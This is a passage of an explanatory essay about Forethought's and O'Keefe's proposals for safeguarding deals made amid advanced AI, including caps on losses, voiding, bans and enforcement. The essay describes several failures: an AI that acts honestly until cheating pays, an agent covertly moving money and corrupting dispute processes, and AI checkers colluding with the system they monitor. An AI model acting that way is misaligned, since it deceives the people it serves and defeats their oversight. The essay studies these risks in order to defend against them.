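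Its main example supposes that the United States and China each have an even chance of getting so far ahead that they could take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so the value of the gamble to each is

0.5 × log₁₀(10,000) + 0.5 × log₁₀(1) = 2

A guaranteed 100 units would be worth the same, because log₁₀(100) is also 2. If they agreed in advance to split everything equally, each would get 5,000. Once one country has a 99% chance of winning, it has little reason to share. Forethought calculates that the combined gain from a deal falls from 98% of all resources at even odds to about 9% at that point.

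These deals are between people or states, and AI only monitors, judges or enforces them. The argument assumes that both sides are ignorant of the same thing, which keeps either from exploiting the other, and that they agree on the odds and know what they would receive. But the town's AI may know quite well how its plan will turn out. The council would then be like a homeowner buying insurance from a company that already knows where lightning will strike.

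Part of the paper does apply to deals with AI. Waiting can do harm, as it would for a town heading for bankruptcy. The paper's guardrails could also help, since they protect people from their own poor judgement whoever the other party is.

### Regret and the Russian vouchers

Forethought worries about people who later realise that they reasoned badly even given what they knew, not about people who lose a fair bet and regret it. Someone might sell her claim to future resources because she can't imagine wanting more than she has, then later think of many things she could have done with them. Society doesn't let children get tattoos or sign long employment contracts for a similar reason. Such mistakes would be especially serious if AI did most of the work and people could no longer earn back what they had lost.

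In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Forethought says most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about share markets and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up extremely rich.

Insiders understood the vouchers well, so advice or a few years' delay would have helped the sellers. A ban on selling would also have hurt families who needed the money for food. But if people who could have learned what they owned did this badly, it is hard to be confident about a council that cannot learn what it is signing.

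### Tests, voiding and caps

Forethought suggests letting people make such deals only if they pass a fairly rigorous test of understanding, which would ideally also screen for good judgement. Some drug trials already use quizzes. A test can catch people who haven't read the terms or have misread them. If nobody can know the outcome, a test can check only whether people understand that. Every councillor would fail a test of the AI's actual plan, so requiring one would amount to a ban. They would pass a test of the outline, but that wouldn't show that they knew what mattered.

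A strict test of understanding could also exclude many people with less schooling from good deals as well as bad ones. In clinical trials, participants with less schooling understood less about randomisation.

Another guardrail, proposed by Forethought, would let an impartial body void a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it, given what was knowable at the time. This goes further than current law. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, and from unconscionable terms, but not merely for poor judgement. The parties could also agree that a future AI model may void the deal if it finds that they planned it badly.

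The simplest safeguard is a cap on what anyone may stake. Forethought gives the example of 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources. She then keeps the other 90%, whatever she has failed to read, foresee or understand. A low limit on a teenager's bank card works the same way.

### What a cap does for the town

In the town's case, each resident would gain $100 from a benign deal and lose $100,000 from a bad one. The council therefore had to be more than 99.9% sure that the deal was benign. If something limits the loss to $1,000, the required confidence becomes

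1,000 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 91%

The council can now accept a failure rate of about 9%. By the rule of three, it needs to see about 3 / 0.09, or 33, comparable deals without a failure, instead of about 3,000. (The exact figure is 32.)

The cap also helps protect against an AI that behaves well until it would gain from cheating, a possibility that a clean record cannot rule out. Being 99% sure that the AI is honest is more than enough for the capped deal, though not for the uncapped one.

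This works only if the cap reduces the loss much more than the gain. Suppose the council follows the 10% example and hands over a tenth of the town's finances. A resident could then lose $10,000, but would gain only $10, and

10,000 / (10,000 + 10) ≈ 99.9%

The required confidence hasn't changed. A smaller stake still makes sense, because a family can recover more easily from losing $10,000 than from losing its pension and house, and the formula doesn't account for this difference.

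The council could instead keep the whole deal and make the company that supplies the AI cover any loss above $1,000 per resident. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, this promise costs the company an average of

0.001 × $99,000 = $99

per resident, almost all of the $100 gain. The company would presumably charge for that, so the town wouldn't get a bargain. But the company knows its AI better than the council does and would now have a strong reason to check it. It would also need to set aside nearly $2 billion for the town's 20,000 residents, since a promise from a bankrupt company is worth nothing.

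A cap on losses must cover all of a person's deals together. A hundred contracts capped at $1,000 each could still cost a resident $100,000 if the same AI ran them all and failed on all of them at once. The cap must also limit how much money the AI can access, because a contract clause limiting losses to $1,000 does not stop an AI that controls the whole account from losing more.

### Contract tools for changes nobody foresaw

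Businesses often sign long contracts without knowing what will happen. O'Keefe (2019), in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, asks which of their legal tools could help agreements survive the arrival of advanced AI. He distinguishes three ways of not knowing. Someone tossing a coin knows the possible results but not which will occur. Someone rolling an unseen die with an unknown number of sides doesn't know the possible results either. Someone about to visit Uzbekistan for the first time knows where she is going but not what it will be like.

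His advice is to leave some decisions until later, when people know more, and to agree now on how to make them:

| Tool | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | One side pays to keep an offer open and decides later | $100 for 30 days to decide whether to buy land | It can only take the offer or leave it |
| Impossibility rules | A court ends a duty when an event destroys a basic assumption of the contract | Fire destroys the building a contractor was repairing | A worse price is seldom enough |
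| Standards | The contract sets a general aim, such as "best efforts" | A distributor promoting a brand of beer | Courts may refuse to enforce a vague aim |
| Renegotiation | Certain events oblige the parties to talk again | A Qatari oil and gas agreement, if new laws or duties upset its finances | The parties may not agree |
| Outside decision | An expert, a dispute board or an arbitrator settles the matter | Large construction projects | The outsider must understand the dispute |

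Courts use the impossibility rules sparingly. In 1944 a California court released a customer from a contract to rent a neon sign after wartime rules restricted lighting at night. But in an example O'Keefe takes from an American summary of contract law, a shipowner whose route through the Suez Canal closes must sail 13,000 miles instead of 10,000 for the same pay. Treaty law has a similar rule for fundamental changes of circumstances, but according to a 2004 review he quotes, no country had ever used it successfully in court.

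These tools suit cases where people will later learn what they don't know now. They are less useful to the town, because a judge or expert in 2040 would see the town's results but might not understand how the AI had produced them. The option is the exception, because a council that pays for the right to renew the contract each year can leave without proving anything. To leave in practice, though, it must be able to manage without the AI, so it would have to keep some accountants and its own records.

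Fixed terms with a review work in much the same way. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed a review after 30 years, and Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources were. When a review became possible in 1991, no country called for one, and the parties agreed to ban mining instead. Nobody had yet found a way to mine Antarctica profitably, so no government had much reason to break away. The parties to a deal about AI could be much more tempted to do so.

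Forethought also points out that as an expiry date approaches, both sides may race for the strongest bargaining position. The agreement could collapse before the review.

### Terms that nobody may agree to

A ban protects people without requiring them to understand the terms. Most democracies forbid selling votes, even when the seller understands the sale. Forethought notes that courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. These rules prevent some good bargains as well as bad ones.

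A ban on particular acts, such as a rule in the town's contract, would miss any act that people have no concept of. Banning a whole subject, such as any contract that gives an AI control of pensions, is safer because a judge can recognise a pension fund without understanding what the AI would do with it. A law could also forbid contracts that outlast the council that signs them. Under either rule, the town would lose some benefits if the AI turned out to be honest.

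### Who decides that a deal was a mistake

Voiding a deal requires a judge, and Forethought admits that it is unclear who should judge, by what standard, and how they could tell a real mistake from ordinary regret. It hopes that society will be wiser after an intelligence explosion and that AI will help judges weigh claims fairly. But later judges will also know how the deal turned out, and people who know that something went wrong tend to think it was foreseeable.

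The voiding rule also gives no relief when nobody could have known the outcome, because then nobody misjudged the deal at the time. It would not help someone whose family pictures from 2012 now train an image generator. In the town's case, the AI may have known what the councillors could not, so the judge would have to decide whether "knowable" in the standard means knowable to people or to anyone, including the AI. Counting what the AI knew would be fairer, because the council's ignorance would otherwise protect the party that profited from it. But the judge would need a way to find out what the AI had known.

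### Undoing a deal after power has shifted

A good judgment is useless if nobody can enforce it. O'Keefe warns that if one side becomes much stronger before a renegotiation, the other may never again get terms as good. He suggests making the stronger side pay heavily if the talks fail, but that would work only if someone could still collect the money. In the history he cites, newly independent governments insisted on reopening colonial-era contracts that were extremely favourable to foreign companies. That shift in power helped the people whom the old contracts had treated badly. If AI keeps becoming more capable, the shift would probably favour the AI's side instead.

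A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objects that powerful parties have often broken their promises. *Law-Following AI 3* draws a parallel with Ukraine, which gave up its nuclear weapons in return for a 1994 promise by Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later, and Ukraine could not get its weapons back.

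Forethought proposes several ways to make great powers keep their agreements. They could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the deal, and punish small violations early. This requires each side to see what the other is building, which may be impossible if the important technology is easy to hide. They could instead build a shared military force controlled by AI systems designed to enforce the agreement. Forethought is somewhat hopeful that something like this could work, but isn't sure.

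The town can't build such a force, so it should avoid arrangements that would take one to undo. If the council keeps the savings in an account that only it can draw on, and lets the AI propose each payment, it can end the deal by stopping the payments. This protection weakens as the town comes to depend on the AI, even if the AI never breaks a rule.

### Checking the checker

Most of these safeguards work only if someone notices a breach, and people may need another AI for that. Forethought suggests that the parties to a deal agree on a model from a developer they both roughly trust, fix the wording of the question they will ask it in advance, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. But the other side's AI may interfere. *Law-Following AI 3* describes how a company's AI agent could evade an agreement by secretly earning money outside the company and passing it to the shareholders,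 or could illegally corrupt the process for settling disputes. It proposes building AI agents that obey the law, but someone would still have to check that they do.

Using several checkers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three AI systems review the town's plan, and each misses a tenth of harmful plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same plan only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

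of the time, or once in 1,000 harmful plans. If their makers trained them on the same material, they may all miss the same tenth, and the second and third opinions add nothing. They might also cooperate with the AI they are supposed to check.

The council can partly test this. Its accountants could write sample plans with hidden faults, then see which checkers find them and whether the checkers miss the same ones. They can also require a checker that objects to a plan to point to a particular payment or clause, so that a person can inspect it, but a checker that finds nothing leaves them nothing to inspect. The sample plans can contain only faults that an accountant can invent, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the checkers could find a fault that no accountant would understand.
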